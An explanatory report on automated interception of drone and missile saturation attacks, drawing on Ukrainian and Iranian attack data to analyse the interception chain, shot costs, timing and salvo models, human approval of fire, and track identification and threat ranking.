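# Automated interception of drone and missile saturation attacks

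## What a saturation attack is and how an interception works

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. A saturation attack uses more drones or missiles than the defence can engage in the time available. The attacker expects to lose many of them, often most, and relies on the rest getting past while the defence is busy. Cheap drones have made such attacks routine in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These attacks make it harder to decide what to shoot at, with which weapon, and when, work that armed forces already divide between people and computers.

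*3 Kyiv bridges struck in massive Russian aerial assault on Ukraine* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the official Ukrainian count for the early hours of 20 November 2026. Russia launched 404 drones, 84 cruise missiles and 27 ballistic missiles. Ukraine shot down or suppressed 380 of the drones, 79 of the cruise missiles and three of the ballistic missiles ("suppressed" usually means that jamming threw a drone off course). That left 24 drones, five cruise missiles and 24 ballistic missiles. Two of these cruise missiles and one of the drones, which was jet-powered, came down in Poland. Ukraine's Air Force recorded strikes at 23 places, and wreckage from intercepted weapons fell at ten more (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*).

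These figures do not show how many of the 404 drones were decoys, which are cheap drones with little or no explosive that Russia sends to draw fire and occupy the defence. The split is known for some earlier nights. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), from a Washington research institute, reports that Russia launched 653 drones on the night of 5–6 December 2025. About 300 were strike drones, so more than half were decoys, and 60 drones hit.

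Whether an attack saturates a defence depends on the defence's capacity at one place and one moment: how many launchers have the target in reach, how many targets each can handle at once, and how many missiles remain loaded. National totals are therefore a poor guide to saturation. On 20 November, most of the cruise missiles flew towards western Ukraine and most of the ballistic missiles towards Kyiv and its surroundings, according to *462 знешкоджені цілі* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. Two dozen ballistic missiles may well saturate the defence of a city that has few weapons able to stop them, while several hundred slow drones spread over a whole country and most of a night may not saturate the defences they face. The totals also can't show whether a defence ran out of time or fired and missed, because both produce the same figures.

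President Volodymyr Zelensky said that groups of missiles arrived 20 to 30 minutes apart that night, which hampered firefighters and repair crews. Attacking in waves also prolongs the strain on the defence, since launchers need reloading and crews tire. Analysts at Re: Russia describe an attack on 15–16 April 2026 that came in two waves, with 44 missiles and 659 drones in total. Ukraine also launches large attacks. Moscow counted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in a single night in November, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).

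### What flies in such an attack

The most common weapon in these attacks is the Shahed-type, a one-way attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The usual model has a propeller and a small piston engine. It flies at roughly 180 km/h, anywhere from treetop height to a few kilometres up, and carries its warhead to coordinates that the crew enters before launch. Air Force Times cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that it costs as little as $35,000, while Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price at $50,000 to $70,000.

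Russia launched 54,538 drones of this family in 2025, decoys included. The monthly count rose from 2,629 in January to a peak of 6,297 in July. Anokhin thinks launches levelled off after that summer because factories had reached their limit or parts were short. If so, that limit has since risen, because the pseudonymous analyst Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, added up the Air Force's daily reports for November 2026 and counted 6,421 drones, with 707 on the heaviest night.

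The drones' engines have changed more than their number. Jet-powered versions made up about 44 per cent of that November total. By August they already made up two thirds of some strikes, though the propeller type was still the majority overall, according to the Air Force's spokesman (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). On the night before 2 December, 52 of 77 drones were jet-powered, and the defence stopped a smaller share of them than of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). One model, the Geran-4, reportedly reaches 500 km/h with a 50 kg payload, though its range is only about 450 km (The Defence Blog, *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*). Jet drones can cruise higher than the propeller type, but the engine makes them more expensive.

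Decoys fly at about the speed of a propeller drone and can look much like one on radar. The best-known models, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, are largely foam and plywood, and Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000. Decoys made up about 40 per cent of all launches in the last quarter of 2025. The share rises in mass attacks and can fall to 20 per cent in small, targeted ones. The overall share may have dropped since 2025. Owl Insight thinks the number of decoys in November 2026 was probably low, but it gives no count, and Frontliner reports Russian plans to build about 50,000 decoys in 2026 alongside 60,000 attack drones. Defenders cannot simply let recognised decoys pass, because some carry explosives, as the Air Force spokesman warned in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

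A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet aircraft with a large warhead. The Russian types fly at 700 to 900 km/h and often stay below 100 metres near the target, where hills and the curve of the earth hide them from ground radar. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then follows an arc. The short-range Iskander-M climbs to around 50 km and travels at about two kilometres a second. Price estimates for both kinds vary widely, but most are a million dollars or more. Both are also scarcer than drones. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* counts nearly 150 ballistic missiles in October 2025, one of the highest monthly totals of the war, alongside 5,298 drones.

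The drones and missiles work together. Anokhin argues that in attacks with more than 400 drones, the drones are meant to hit targets "but more importantly, to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses", so that the costly missiles get through. This would explain why the largest attacks in his data tend to have the lowest hit rates, sometimes only 5 per cent of the drones launched, against 40 to 50 per cent in some attacks with 100 to 200. But the comparison is confounded by distance, because many small raids strike cities near the front, which leaves the defence little time, while the large ones cross much of the country. In either case, a low hit rate among the drones is weak evidence that saturation failed, because the effect would show up in how many missiles get through. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that drones caused only 28 per cent of the total destruction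 in July 2026, down from about 40 per cent in 2025, as Russia fired more cruise missiles.

### The steps of an interception

Air defence crews and manuals divide the work in slightly different ways, but the sequence is always much the same.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar echoes, engine noise, heat, sightings | A contact: something at one place at one moment |
| Track | Successive contacts | A track: the running record of one object, with position, speed and heading |
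| Identify | The track, radio replies, flight plans | A label: friendly, civilian, hostile or unknown |
| Rank | Labelled tracks, a list of sites to protect | The tracks in order of danger |
| Assign | The ranking, the state of each weapon | A pairing of weapon and target |
| Approve | The proposed pairing | An order to fire or to hold |
| Guide | The target's latest position | Steering commands, up to impact |
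| Assess | What the sensors pick up after the shot | A verdict: destroyed, missed or unclear |

When a propeller drone crosses the border at night, a radar may pick up an echo, lose it behind a ridge and find it again, while microphones on the ground pick up the engine. Software has to work out whether the radar and the microphones have detected the same object. Once it has a steady track, the system compares the object with the aircraft expected in the area. Friendly military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies to a coded radio query. A drone doesn't reply, but neither does an airliner without military equipment or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Because a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, the system also has to use its speed, height and route as evidence.

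Ranking, or threat evaluation, orders the tracks by how likely each is to do harm, how soon and how badly. A drone ten minutes from a power station can rank below a missile two minutes from a hospital. Weapon-target assignment then decides which interceptor or gun engages which target. This means balancing the kill probability, the chance that one shot destroys its target, against the need to save interceptors and ammunition for the next wave.

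Once a shot is approved, how much a person steers the weapon depends on its type. Many air defence missiles steer themselves in the last seconds. Pilots do more of the steering with interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that ram another drone or explode beside it. The officer who commands drone operations in Lazar's Group, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, says in Air Force Times that the group's pilots mostly fly by hand. They first use radar tracks, acoustic sensors and a shared battle-management display to reach the right area of sky.

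The last step, judging whether the target was destroyed, is difficult because a target that vanishes from radar may have crashed or may have dropped below the radar's view and flown on. Wrongly judging a target destroyed produces a leaker, an attacker that gets past the defence, while wrongly judging it missed wastes another shot.

An error in one of the eight steps carries into the later ones, so a machine that performs the other seven well can still shoot down an airliner. If the identification is wrong, flawless ranking and assignment only bring the weapon to the wrong aircraft faster, and whoever approves the shot will see a proposal that looks sound but misidentifies the target.

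### Layers, and what a shot costs

No single weapon suits all these targets, so a layered defence combines weapons of different ranges, giving later layers a chance to stop what earlier ones miss. Long-range missiles, such as those of the American Patriot system, form the outer layer and are among the few weapons that can stop a ballistic missile. Medium-range systems, such as the Norwegian-American NASAMS, intercept cruise missiles and aircraft. Guns, interceptor drones and jammers work at shorter range. Jammers cut a drone off from satellite navigation or from its operator. Ukraine used most of these kinds of defence on 20 November. The Texty report lists aircraft, missile troops, electronic warfare and drone units, and mobile fire groups, which are crews with machine guns or light cannon on trucks.

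Lasers and high-power microwaves are newer. A laser heats one target until a vital part fails, which requires seconds of steady aim and fairly clear air. A microwave weapon disrupts or burns out electronics and can affect several drones at once, but only at short range. Ukraine has put an experimental laser into service in Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026).

The price per shot differs greatly between layers. The table compares the shot prices given in Air Force Times with the price of a Shahed-type drone ($35,000, the low estimate) and a decoy ($2,500).

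| Shot | Cost per shot | Multiple of a $35,000 Shahed | Multiple of a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | over $3 million | about 86 | about 1,200 |
| NASAMS missile | slightly over $1 million | about 29 | about 400 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | about 0.1 | 1.2–2 |

Machine-gun fire is even cheaper. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons consume little besides electricity with each use, so most of their cost is in the equipment and crew.

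Some shots also miss, so the average cost of a kill is the price of a shot divided by its kill probability. An interceptor drone that costs $5,000 and has the 60 per cent success rate Zelensky has claimed would cost about $8,300 per target destroyed. That is much less than the price of a Shahed but more than the price of a decoy, even though this is the cheapest interceptor in the table.

Price ratios can mislead, because a $3 million missile that saves a power station is worth its price whatever the drone cost. The number of missiles in stock is a tighter constraint. Firing one Patriot missile at each of the 404 drones on 20 November would have cost $1.2 billion and left far fewer missiles for the ballistic attack on Kyiv. The defence therefore has to distinguish cheap targets from dangerous ones quickly and assign each to the right layer. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* points out that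 jet drones make this harder, since they outrun the mobile fire groups and have to be met with more expensive interceptors.

### Where the person stands

These systems can operate under three levels of human control. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes engagements and fires only if a person approves each one. In automatic mode, it engages whatever meets preset criteria unless a person watching stops it. In the third arrangement, someone chooses the criteria and switches the system on, perhaps hours before a target appears, and nobody is watching or able to intervene once one does. Writers on autonomous weapons often call the three "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

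These names describe little beyond the approval step. Computers usually do the tracking in all three arrangements, and a homing missile steers itself to impact whether or not an officer approved the launch. A Ukrainian pilot who steers an interceptor into a drone by hand may still depend entirely on software to detect it. Calling a whole system "autonomous" or "under human control" therefore gives little information about which steps a person performs. A person's role also depends heavily on the time available, which ranges from many minutes for a slow drone to almost none for a ballistic missile.

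Anyone judging such a system or drafting a defensive exemption needs to consider each of the eight steps and decide whether people can leave it to the machine, and under what limits. A defensive exemption is a rule that spares systems used only to intercept incoming attacks from the limits placed on other autonomous weapons.

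## Working out whether people can keep up

People who want air defence weapons to fire without a person's approval usually argue that humans are too slow. They may mean that a single missile, perhaps ten seconds away, will arrive before anyone can decide what to do about it, or that each drone leaves minutes to decide but too many arrive together for the crews to get to them all. Extra crews help only with the second problem.

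Oleksandr Saienko, a Ukrainian colonel, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that a delay of a few dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h, so automation "becomes a requirement". Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that an attacker can send more targets a minute than an operator can handle.

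### The time for one decision

A radar near the surface cannot detect a low-flying target beyond the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which the target comes into view is

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly around the earth. For a ship's radar 16 metres above the water and a missile skimming the sea at 4 metres, the square roots are 4 and 2, which makes d about 25 km. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that in 82 seconds.

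The crew can't use all 82 seconds. If the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 km out, it must leave within about 60 seconds of when the missile first appears. If the crew also wants ten seconds to judge the result and time for another shot after a miss, it has to detect, track and identify the missile and fire within about 39 seconds. A crew that fires later than that, but within the 60 seconds, gets only one shot. With a kill probability of 0.7 per shot, firing after 50 seconds instead of 35 cuts the chance of stopping the missile from 91 to 70 per cent.

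Over the same 25 km, a propeller drone at 180 km/h takes about 8 minutes and a jet drone at 500 km/h takes 3. Drones tend to fly higher than 4 metres. Over flat ground, the same radar could detect a drone flying at 100 metres from 58 km away, which leaves 19 minutes to respond to the propeller drone and 7 to the jet. In that time, an officer can look at a track, phone a neighbouring unit and check a flight plan.

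The available time also depends on where the sensor is. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could see the sea-skimming missile from about 400 km away, or 22 minutes before impact. Keeping such an aircraft aloft is expensive, and the ship's radar still can't guide an interceptor beyond its horizon. Even so, people seem too slow partly because there are too few high or forward sensors.

Gun crews have much less time. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone can't explain a tenfold drop, since an increase from 180 to 500 km/h would cut a minute to about 22 seconds. The rest probably comes from height and position. A Ukrainian crew told ArmyInform (2025), a Ukrainian military news outlet,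 that its Browning machine gun is effective to about 2 km. A jet drone that passes directly overhead stays within that range for 29 seconds at low altitude, but only nine seconds at 1,900 metres. A gunner who wanted more radar told the Kyiv Independent that the crew had "five or six seconds" even for ordinary Shaheds, because the drones flew so low that the crew saw them late.

A computer would make better use of six seconds than a person would, but it would not help against drones beyond the gun's range. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a crew near Kyiv that watched jet drones pass all night out of reach of its machine guns. Most Ukrainian interceptor drones can't catch a 500 km/h drone from behind, since the fastest typically reach 300 to 400 km/h. They have to launch early enough to meet it from the front, so a quicker decision helps them.

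Jet drones burn so much fuel at top speed that on long routes they slow to roughly the pace of an ordinary Shahed, and interceptor drones can then catch them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). The time argument is therefore strongest for cities near the launch sites, where the whole flight may last only a few minutes.

### Too many targets at once

For the argument from numbers, suppose 100 drones come within reach of 20 interceptor crews and stay there for 30 minutes. Each attempt occupies a crew for six minutes, from choosing the target to being ready for the next. The kill probability is 0.68, an average success rate that Zelensky has given for interceptor drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. Each crew makes five attempts, so together they make 100, one per drone, and about 32 drones get through.

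If each attempt takes two minutes, the crews have time for 300 attempts, or three per drone. The chance that a drone survives all three is 0.32³, or about 3.3 per cent, so about three of the 100 drones get through. If the crews check each result before shooting again, they fire 100 interceptors on the first try, 32 on the second and 10 on the third, 142 in all. If they fire three at every drone without checking, they use 300 for the same result.

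Faster attempts thus cut the number of drones that get through by nine tenths, but they don't require a machine to choose the targets. Crews spend most of the six minutes launching and flying the interceptor. If approval takes ten seconds, removing it still leaves each crew with only five attempts. The autonomous interceptor that Ukraine tested in Kharkiv region automates 95 per cent of the process, according to the defence minister, but an operator still selects each target on a screen and orders the strike. Adding crews would also work, provided that someone can find, train and equip them. Thirty-five crews that need six minutes per attempt would let through about as few drones as 20 crews that need two minutes.

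Approval becomes the bottleneck when one officer must approve every shot. With 142 shots in 30 minutes, that officer would have to decide every 13 seconds, which leaves little time to do more than agree. If 20 crews split the decisions, each would make about seven, or one every four minutes.

Some crews already work much faster than that. One crew shot down 17 drones in one night over Khmelnytskyi region using a Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun vehicle with its own radar and aiming computer. UNITED24 Media reports that only seconds passed between targets. The drones came one after another in the same direction, which made the work easier.

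### Why a defence fails suddenly

When a defence has a fixed capacity, the number of drones that get through can rise much faster than the size of the attack. At two minutes per attempt, the 20 crews can make up to three attempts at each of 200 drones, checking the result before trying again, and about seven drones get through. Against 300 drones, they can make only one attempt at each, and 96 get through. The attack is half as large again, but about fourteen times as many drones get through. Beyond 300, the crews can make no more kills, so each extra drone adds one to the number that get through.

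Naval analysts have studied the same pattern in missile fights between ships. The basic equation comes from Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*. In a common notation it reads

ΔB = (αA − zB) / w

Fleet A has A ships, and each fires α accurate missiles. Fleet B has B ships, each of which can stop z missiles and goes out of action after w hits. ΔB is the number of ships fleet B loses, which can't be below zero or above B. Three ships that can each stop eight missiles lose nothing to a salvo of 24. If the attacker fires 30, a quarter more, six get through, and if two hits disable a ship, all three are lost. Real defences miss some missiles well before their limit and stop some beyond it, so their losses rise along a steep curve instead of starting abruptly at the limit.

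A model of missile defence from Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, adds the sensors. The probability of destroying one warhead is

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

where k is the kill probability of one shot, n is the number of shots, and P(track) is the probability that the system detects, tracks and correctly classifies the warhead and that nothing else fails which would spoil every shot. More shots push the bracket towards 1, but they leave P(track) where it is. If W warheads arrive, the probability of stopping all of them is K multiplied by itself W times. Wilkening worked this out for ten warheads and a required 80 per cent chance that none gets through. K then has to be at least 0.978, so if P(track) is below that, no number of interceptors and no speed of firing will meet the goal.

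The formula also assumes that the shots are independent, so that a miss is no evidence about whether the next shot will hit. Wilkening lists reasons why they may not be. A near miss can knock the target off course or change how it looks to the sensors, and a radar that has to guide many interceptors at once may guide each of them worse. Software can also make the shots dependent, since a guidance program that can't recognise a new type of drone will probably fail on the third attempt for the same reason as on the first.

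For the 100 drones, a success rate of 0.68 could mean that each attempt has a 68 per cent chance of destroying its target, or that 68 of the drones are easy to hit and 32, perhaps those in cloud, are impossible to hit. Both give the same average after one attempt, but after three attempts about three drones are left in the first case and 32 in the second. The table compares these and other changes to the example, all with 100 drones and 30 minutes.

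| Crews and pace | Other conditions | Interceptors fired | Leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 crews, 6 minutes | One try per drone | 100 | 32 |
| 35 crews, 6 minutes | Up to three tries, results checked | 142 | 3 |
| 20 crews, 2 minutes | Up to three tries, results checked | 142 | 3 |
| 20 crews, 2 minutes | Three tries, no checking | 300 | 3 |
| 20 crews, 2 minutes | Only 100 interceptors in stock | 100 | 32 |
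| 20 crews, 2 minutes | Sensors never find 10 of the drones | 128 | 13 |
| 20 crews, 2 minutes | 32 drones impossible to hit | 164 | 32 |

With only 100 interceptors, the fast defence does no better than the slow one. Firing faster without checking makes a shortage worse, because it uses more than twice as many interceptors and ends with the same three leakers. Time and ammunition are partly interchangeable here, because a crew with time to check the result of a shot before firing again uses fewer interceptors than one that has to fire several at once.

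### What happened in the Iranian attacks

Iran fired large salvos at Israel in April and October 2024 and during the twelve-day war of June 2025. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, it also fired at American bases and Gulf states. Most of the detailed counts come from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank that favours close defence ties with Israel. Estimates of American stocks come from CSIS.

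| Attack | Launched | Result | Interceptors spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | Israel reported stopping 99 per cent; a few ballistic missiles hit | No full public count |
| October 2024 | About 180 to 200 ballistic missiles | Around 30 impacts at one air base, Nevatim | About a dozen from US ships; no full public count |
| June 2025 | About 550 to 574 ballistic missiles, besides drones | 273 intercepted, 49 hits | Perhaps 14 per cent of US THAAD stock, besides other types |
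| 2026 war, to late July | Missiles and drones at several countries | Over 90 per cent intercepted in JINSA's wartime count | About 1,500 Patriots and 174 to 218 THAADs from US stocks |

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is an American system that hits ballistic missiles at the edge of the atmosphere or above it.

The success rate depends on which missiles one counts. JINSA (2025) reports that in June 2025 the defenders intercepted 273 missiles that threatened populated areas, bases or infrastructure, and that 49 hit. That is a success rate of 85 per cent against 322 dangerous missiles, close to the 86 per cent in JINSA's *Defending Israel Against the Iranian Missile Threat*. An earlier JINSA count put the total fired at 574 (with 57 hits), and 49 hits out of 574 would mean that 91 per cent did no harm. The other 250 or so missiles either failed or headed for places the defenders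 saw no need to protect. Letting the latter land saves interceptors, so not every missile that lands is a failure of the defence.

Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel used more weapons than its October attack that year but did less damage. More than half of the weapons in April were slow drones that took hours to arrive, which gave Israeli, American and other aircraft time to hunt them. In October, Iran launched nearly 200 ballistic missiles and no drones, and many more missiles got through. This fits the idea that the time defenders have to respond matters more than the number of weapons launched. It is weak evidence, though, because Israel may have chosen to let missiles fall on parts of an air base, and because about half of the ballistic missiles in April failed on their own, according to American officials.

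None of these attacks produced the kind of sudden collapse that occurs in Hughes's model. Iran may never have exceeded the defence's capacity in a single salvo, or the defenders may have stayed within that capacity by choosing which weapons to ignore. The published results also don't show that any missile got through because a person approved a shot too late. A ballistic missile takes about twelve minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, and satellites detect the launch, so crews have at least some warning before their own engagement time begins.

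The strain on interceptor stocks was much clearer. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) cites CSIS estimates that the Patriot stock had fallen by 55 per cent by the ceasefire of 8 April and by about 65 per cent by late July. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that this left between 759 and 827 Patriots, and that 234 to 278 of 452 THAADs remained. Estimates differ widely. Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report that the war had used up nearly 80 per cent of the THAADs but only half of the Patriots.

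At the current output of 183 a year, replacing some 1,500 Patriots would take about eight years, based on the CSIS figures. Delivery takes about three and a half years after a contract is signed. The Pentagon has since announced a seven-year production deal worth $58.6 billion to speed this up, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate partly because of the shortage. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects that American forces may have to take more risks with interceptions. This could mean saving missiles for the most valuable targets, according to Army Times (2026). How best to ration them is a question for weapon-target assignment, but firing faster will not increase the supply.

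Sensors can fail too. The United States has only 13 THAAD radars, and Small Wars Journal notes that the interceptors are useless without them. Iran appears to have understood this. Ari Cicurel of JINSA told Fox News that Iran entered the war with a plan to dismantle the architecture behind the interceptions, and that it used cluster munitions, warheads that scatter many small bombs, to score more hits. In Ukraine, bad weather is often enough to let drones through. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* quotes a Ukrainian who says that in cloud or fog "almost 100%" of the Shaheds can get past the interceptor crews, even when the interceptors have a guidance system. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that jet drones may also be able to evade some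 acoustic sensors by making a silent final approach.

Kill probability is the hardest limit to know in advance. Wilkening reports that designers in the late 1990s expected 0.80 to 0.85 per shot from their new missile interceptors, but the Patriots fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991 had apparently achieved between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly less. The Iraqi missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved, which unintentionally confused the defence. Four independent shots stop a missile 99.8 per cent of the time if each has a kill probability of 0.8, but only 31 per cent of the time if each has 0.09. At the lower figure, using a computer to fire the four shots a few seconds sooner changes little.

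### The case for letting the machine fire

Even with these limits, stopping incoming missiles and drones is the strongest case for letting a weapon fire without a person approving each shot. The intended target has nobody aboard, and there may be too little time for a person to do anything useful. The defenders also know what they are protecting, so they can restrict the weapon to objects heading for one ship or one power station. A system that hunts for vehicles across a battlefield has none of these advantages.

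All three conditions hold for the ship with 82 seconds, provided that the incoming object is a missile. They hold less well for a propeller drone over a populated country, because the crew has minutes and the debris falls where people live. In that case, the 100-drone example supports automating flight and guidance while a person still chooses the targets.

A critic can accept the argument for the ship and still object that it doesn't justify standing permission to fire. Although nobody can examine a missile properly in 39 seconds, an officer can check a sector of sky beforehand. The officer might confirm that no friendly or civilian aircraft will be there, then allow the system, for the next 20 minutes, to engage anything that enters the sector above a certain speed and heads for the ship. One considered decision would replace dozens of hurried ones, and the system would still fire at machine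 speed. A defensive exemption limited to temporary approvals like this would be narrower than one that allowed standing permission.

How well this works depends on what else is flying. At sea, far from air routes, an officer may be able to clear a sector with some confidence. Around Kyiv, F-16s hunt the fastest jet drones in the same airspace that the ground crews defend, so permission to fire at anything fast would cover the defenders' own aircraft. Ara's *Jet-powered and very fast drones, the new Russian weapon* also reports that Russia has begun to send jet drones three or four at a time, every half hour or so, day and night. Such small groups hardly saturate a defense, but an officer would have to keep renewing a 20-minute window all day, and after 40 or 50 renewals is unlikely to check the sky as carefully as at the start.

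## Identifying tracks and ranking threats

Officers who clear a sector of sky and machines that fire into one both work from a display of tracks. Each track is inferred from patchy measurements, so it can contain errors about whether anything is there, how many objects there are, and whose they are.

### From detections to one track

When a new detection arrives, the software predicts where each existing track should be and draws a region called a gate around each prediction. A detection inside a gate updates that track, and one outside every gate starts a new track. The size of the gate depends on how accurate the sensors are. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives typical figures for surveillance radars. A long-range radar updates every ten seconds with a bearing error of 0.5 to 2 degrees, and a short-range one updates every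 second with an error of about 0.1 degrees.

At 100 km, an error of one degree shifts an object's measured position sideways by 1.7 km. If two radars' positions for one drone differ by that much, a narrow gate produces duplicate tracks, and the defence may send two interceptors after the same target. A gate wide enough to absorb the error can merge two drones flying a kilometre apart, and one of them may then get through unnoticed.

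False tracks come from birds, echoes off the ground, signals that reach the radar by an indirect path, and jamming. Systems usually guard against them by waiting for several detections before confirming a track. Three detections take at least 20 seconds with the long-range radar, but only two seconds with the short-range one.

Other sensors fill gaps. A camera gives an accurate direction and a picture but usually no distance, and it is of little use in cloud. A radio receiver can pick up a drone's video link, but it can't detect a drone that flies to preset coordinates without transmitting. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, cite a warning that a badly designed method of combining sensor data can do worse than the worst single sensor. For example, a misaligned radar can shift accurate tracks out of position if the software gives its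 data as much weight as data from the other sensors.

Ukraine's Sky Fortress network covers a wide area cheaply. Its almost 10,000 acoustic sensors cost under $500 each, locate drones and send targeting information to gun crews, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). The sensors are microphones on six-foot poles, linked to phones. Shevko (2025) puts their number at 9,500 in *Ukraine builds low-cost Sky Fortress to detect Russian Shahed drones*. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* said acoustic sensors cover the whole country up to 1,000 metres for less than €50 million. NATO has committed funding for 15,000 newer sensors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*.

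If 10,000 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine's 600,000 square kilometres, they would be nearly 8 km apart, so many drones are probably within earshot of only one or two at a time. A single microphone can detect an engine but not locate it. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* describes a four-microphone unit, under development for another network, that should give the direction to within about 5 degrees. Defenders could locate a drone by crossing the bearings from two such units, without switching on a radar.

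Sound also arrives late, taking about nine seconds to travel 3 km. In that time, a propeller drone moves about 440 metres and a jet drone at 500 km/h moves about 1.2 km. Unless the software corrects for this delay, it will place the drone behind its true position and may create a duplicate track beside the radar track. Acoustic sensors may not detect a jet drone cruising above 1,000 metres.

In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) simulated defending drones that hunted an attacking swarm, to measure how much poor sensing weakens the defence. The defenders stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers with perfect sensing, but 85.6 per cent when the chance of detection fell with distance and noise.

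### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it supports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A valid coded reply is strong evidence of a friend | Faulty or wrongly coded equipment gives no valid reply; an enemy may capture a working set |
| Civil transponder | The aircraft broadcasts an identity and height | A crew can switch it off; an attacker can broadcast a false identity |
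| Flight plan | Someone announced a flight like this one | Delays and diversions break the match; many small aircraft file no plan |
| Air corridor | The aircraft keeps to a route for friendly or civil traffic | Attackers can follow the route; storms push airliners off it |
| Speed and height | Some types cannot fly this way | Different types overlap |
| Radar signature | Approximate size, sometimes the type of engine | It changes with the viewing angle; engine analysis needs a long look, usually at short range |
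| Image classifier | The type, if the view is clear | Cloud, darkness, distance, and types missing from the training images |

The lack of an IFF reply, a transponder signal or a matching flight plan is only weak evidence of an attack. Yet under wartime rules listed in Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 paper, a wrong response to an IFF query is enough to classify an aircraft as hostile or unknown. Such a rule is safe only if friendly equipment works. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet whose IFF signal had failed to get through.

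Speed, height and radar signature are more useful for identifying the object, but often leave two candidates. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, note that bombers and airliners move alike and have similar radar signatures, as do military and civilian helicopters. Their software, designed for combat aircraft, can therefore assign belief to a pair of types as well as to each one. Suppose a classifier gives 0.45 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner". A system that used only the highest score would report "bomber". Their formula moves more belief to the pair the closer the two scores are, so here "bomber or airliner" gets 0.70 and the separate labels keep about 0.05 each.

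The software correctly identified the type of target 88 per cent of the time in simulated data with eight types. That is too low to justify firing without a further check, and accuracy would probably be lower with real sensors. The "uncertain" label is still useful because it gives an officer a reason to phone air traffic control. But that safeguard is lost if "uncertain" counts as "unknown" and the rules allow fire at unknown aircraft.

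### Scoring the threat

In the systems covered by Roux and van Vuuren's 2007 review, threat evaluation starts with tracks that earlier software has classed as hostile or unknown, and the operator has permission to engage any of them. The ranking depends on an aircraft's capability, or the damage it could do, and its intent, which the software has to infer from its heading, height and manoeuvres.

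Much of the rest is geometry. The closest point of approach is where a track would pass nearest to the defended site if it kept its course and speed. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, adds the time the object would need to turn there and fly straight to the site:

time before hit = time to closest approach + distance at closest approach / speed

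In this example, three tracks near a power station do not answer radio queries. Track A is a propeller drone flying straight at the station at 180 km/h, four minutes away. Track B is a cruise missile at 900 km/h that will pass 2.5 km from the station in two minutes. If it turned toward the station at that point, it would hit 130 seconds from now. Track C is an airliner climbing at 720 km/h with a broken transponder. It took off late, so it no longer matches its flight plan. It will pass 4 km from the station in two minutes, and the same calculation gives 140 seconds.

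A rule-based system might rate a track "high" if it has no reply, no matching flight plan and less than 180 seconds before a hit. Such rules are easy to check, but they ignore uncertainty in the measurements. The airliner and the missile both rate "high", while the drone drops to "medium".

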